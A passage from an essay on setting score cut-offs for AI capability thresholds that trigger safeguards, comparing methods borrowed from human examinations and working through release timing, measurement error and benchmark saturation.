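A rule for two methods could take the same form. For the 100-task test, safeguards might begin with the first model that reaches the lower cut score. If the cut scores are more than ten tasks apart, the developer would repeat both methods with new people. The lower score would stay in force in the meantime, and the developer would have to publish a reason for any later change.

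The developer should also fix the number of methods beforehand, because the lowest of several cut scores tends to fall as more methods are added. If the cut scores from different methods vary around 55 with a standard deviation of 8, the lower of two will average about 50 and the lowest of four about 47. Otherwise, critics could push the developer into ever earlier safeguards by adding more methods, or the developer could abandon the rule for fear of this.

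The final step is to publish both cut scores, the number and background of the people involved in setting each, the test conditions, and the score that the developer adopted. STREAM already has a criterion for describing notable disagreements about how to interpret results. It also covers comparisons with human experts and, for developers that have not made such a comparison, substitutes such as an expert panel. In one of its invented examples, eight biosecurity specialists agree that a score above 65 percent is highly concerning. A developer that both tested people and convened a panel would have most of what it needs for a second cut score.

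Secrecy can hinder this check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A developer can keep its tasks secret and still publish two numbers, so that outsiders could at least see how far apart the interpretations were.

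### Eight months between two cut scores

Suppose the panel's cut score is 45 and the group comparison's is 62. The developer releases four models, four months apart:

| Model | Month of release | Tasks completed | Reaches 45? | Reaches 62? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 38 | No | No |
| Model 2 | 4 | 49 | Yes | No |
| Model 3 | 8 | 58 | Yes | No |
| Model 4 | 12 | 66 | Yes | Yes |

Safeguards start in month 4 under the panel's cut score and in month 12 under the group comparison's, so the 17-task gap between the scores makes a difference of eight months. The choice of method changes the treatment of only Models 2 and 3.

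A larger gap in points doesn't always mean a longer gap in months, because scores jump from one model to the next. Cut scores of 50 and 57 are seven tasks apart, but Model 3 is the first to reach either, so safeguards start at the same time under both. Cut scores of 49 and 50 are one task apart, but lead to safeguards four months apart. A report on a gap should therefore give it in both points and months.

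The eight months are also uncertain because of the test itself. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of similar tasks, a score near 50 has a standard error of about

√(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 tasks

With another sample of equally hard tasks, Model 2 could easily have scored 44, or Model 3 could have scored 62. Either change alone would have cut the gap to four months.

Developers can also release real models faster than this. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, the same four scores would put the two cut scores five months apart. Because the models would be improving faster, a developer would have less time to investigate the difference before a model crossed both cut scores.

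### Where the comparison with examinations breaks down

An examination board can see how many more candidates would fail if it raised its passing score, but an AI developer has only a handful of models, each meant to be better than the last. The share of models above a cut score depends mostly on which model the count starts from, so it can't serve as a failure rate. This rules out the compromise methods of Hofstee and Beuk, which rely on an acceptable failure or pass rate. It also means a panel can't use pass rates to check whether its cut score is reasonable. The organisers could instead show the panel how some older, well-understood models scored, leaving out any model awaiting release.

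A more serious problem for the group comparison is that models' skills don't go together the way people's do. METR's latest tests found that models are still weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

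Suppose 70 of the 100 hacking tasks are mainly coding and 30 need judgment, such as deciding which part of a network is worth attacking. A person who scores 62 might complete 44 coding tasks and 18 judgment tasks. A model could get the same total from 60 coding tasks and 2 judgment tasks. If the attack needs both skills, the person may be able to carry it out while the model can't. Separate cut scores for the two parts would reveal this difference. If the threshold covers help the model gives people as well as what it can do alone, the developer would also have to consider that a human attacker could supply the missing judgment.

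Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, identify a related problem with the scores themselves. The standard theories of human testing treat mistakes as random, so that they largely cancel out over many questions. But a model's performance can shift systematically with the wording of a question, the settings or the surrounding conversation. In simplified form, they write

score = ability + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

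Adding more tasks reduces random error but not an effect that all the tasks share. Jo and Wilson applied different theories of capability to the same benchmark results and got systematically different interpretations. A developer can limit the problem by running each task with several wordings and settings, then checking whether the model stays on the same side of both cut scores.

AI tests also wear out. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, meaning that the top models' scores were too close together to rank them reliably. Their index is

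saturation = e^(−R²)

where R is the difference between the best and fifth-best scores, divided by the standard error of that difference. They deliberately use a large standard error, treating a 100-task test as though it had only √100 = 10 tasks. If the best model completed 97 of the 100 tasks and the fifth-best completed 93, the index would be 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they class as high saturation.

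A saturated test can still show that a model is above a cut score of 62, but it would be useless for a higher threshold with a cut score of 95, where small differences at the top decide the result. Having experts write the questions helped protect benchmarks from saturation, but keeping the questions private did not seem to, so a developer should spend its money on expert task writers.

Cotra gives an example based on METR's estimates of the longest tasks a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but the 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the model could already complete almost all of the test's tasks. If a company had set its threshold at 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model had crossed it. METR has since added much longer tasks, but Kinniment,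 Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still report that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

There are fewer outside checks for AI thresholds than for licences. A licensing board can check whether practitioners who barely passed draw more complaints. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) reports very few direct measurements of harm from AI, so experts have to estimate it. In one example from that pilot study, an expert learns that a model can solve a particular hacking task and raises the estimated chance of success at creating malware by 5 percent. Successful safeguards further limit the evidence because they prevent attacks that would have shown where the threshold belonged.

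The two possible mistakes may also differ in severity much more than they do in most examinations. Starting safeguards eight months early costs money and blocks some legitimate users, while starting them eight months late could allow an attack that nobody can undo. If the developer has released the model's weights for anyone to download, it can't take them back. Averaging the two cut scores, a natural compromise for a school test, gives 53.5 here and leaves Model 2 without safeguards. But acting too early is also risky, because, as Gekker and colleagues warn, an overly strict evaluation may make evaluators lose the trust they need when a real danger appears.

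### What carries over from Jaeger's ratios

A developer with only the panel's 45 has no basis for using Jaeger's median ratio of about 1.5 to calculate a margin of error. Dividing and multiplying 45 by that ratio gives a range from 30 to 67.5, which contains all four models' scores. But the ratio came from particular methods, panels and educational tests, most of them very unlike a set of hacking tasks.

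The ratio also depends on tasks that are irrelevant to the decision. Suppose the developer adds 100 easy tasks that any relevant person or model can complete. The cut scores become 145 and 162, and every model's score also rises by 100. The same models reach the cut scores at the same times, but the ratio falls from 1.38 to 1.12. Jaeger's ratios between failure rates can't be calculated here, because there are no failure rates.

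The reasoning behind using several methods does carry over to AI capability thresholds, because it doesn't depend on what is being tested. If the developer convenes ten panels that all use the Angoff-type method, it will learn how much panels differ, and the average will be very stable. But the method affects all ten results in the same way, so the developer can't find out how large that effect is by repeating the method, however carefully.

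One comparison gives only a rough estimate of that variance. The 17-task gap in the example could partly reflect an unusually cautious panel or an unusually skilled group of recruits, so the rule above requires new people for both methods when the gap is large.

### The case for a single threshold

There are good reasons to prefer one method and one number. Engineers, regulators and the public can all understand a rule that safeguards start at 45. Gekker and colleagues want the threshold settled before testing because a dispute at the end is much more damaging, and two cut scores may seem to invite one. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* makes a similar practical argument, that decision-makers often need one clear number even though it loses information. (Irregular was formerly Pattern Labs, where Gekker and colleagues worked, so these are not two independent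 opinions.)

Speed matters too. McCaslin and colleagues mention past releases where staff had only days or hours to consider the results. Anthropic found that some laboratory studies take so long that stronger models are available before the studies finish. If a company has two numbers and no firm rule for choosing between them, it can pick the one that lets it release its model.

Most of this is an argument for a single trigger, and a developer can use two methods to set one. In the example, the rule makes 45 the trigger, and staff testing a new model only need to compare its score with that number. They and everyone else can see from the 62 that another reasonable method would have set a later trigger. The arguments about what to do with the gap happen before the test, which is when Gekker and colleagues want them.

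The second method need not delay a release either. A laboratory trial measures how much a particular model helps people, so its result starts to become outdated when a better model appears. The group comparison sets a cut score on the test, which the developer can apply to every later model until the tasks become unsuitable. Recruiting and testing people is slow, but it can happen before the next model is ready.

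A single number is also less objective than it looks. Irregular's method groups tasks by difficulty, runs each several times, and finds the difficulty at which the model's success rate falls to a preset figure, such as 10 percent. This figure plays the same role as the response probability in the Bookmark method. If success follows the Rasch curve, choosing 10 percent instead of 50 raises the reported level by 2.2 logits for the same model. A company that wants to avoid safeguards can choose a convenient success rate or a lenient panel before it publishes its threshold, and outsiders will have no other number to compare it with. Using two methods doesn't prevent this, but it makes it harder to hide, especially if an outside group runs one of them.

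A second method is not always worth the cost. If a developer already applies the full safeguards to every model it releases, moving the cut score from 45 to 62 would not change what it does, and the money would be better spent testing whether those safeguards work.
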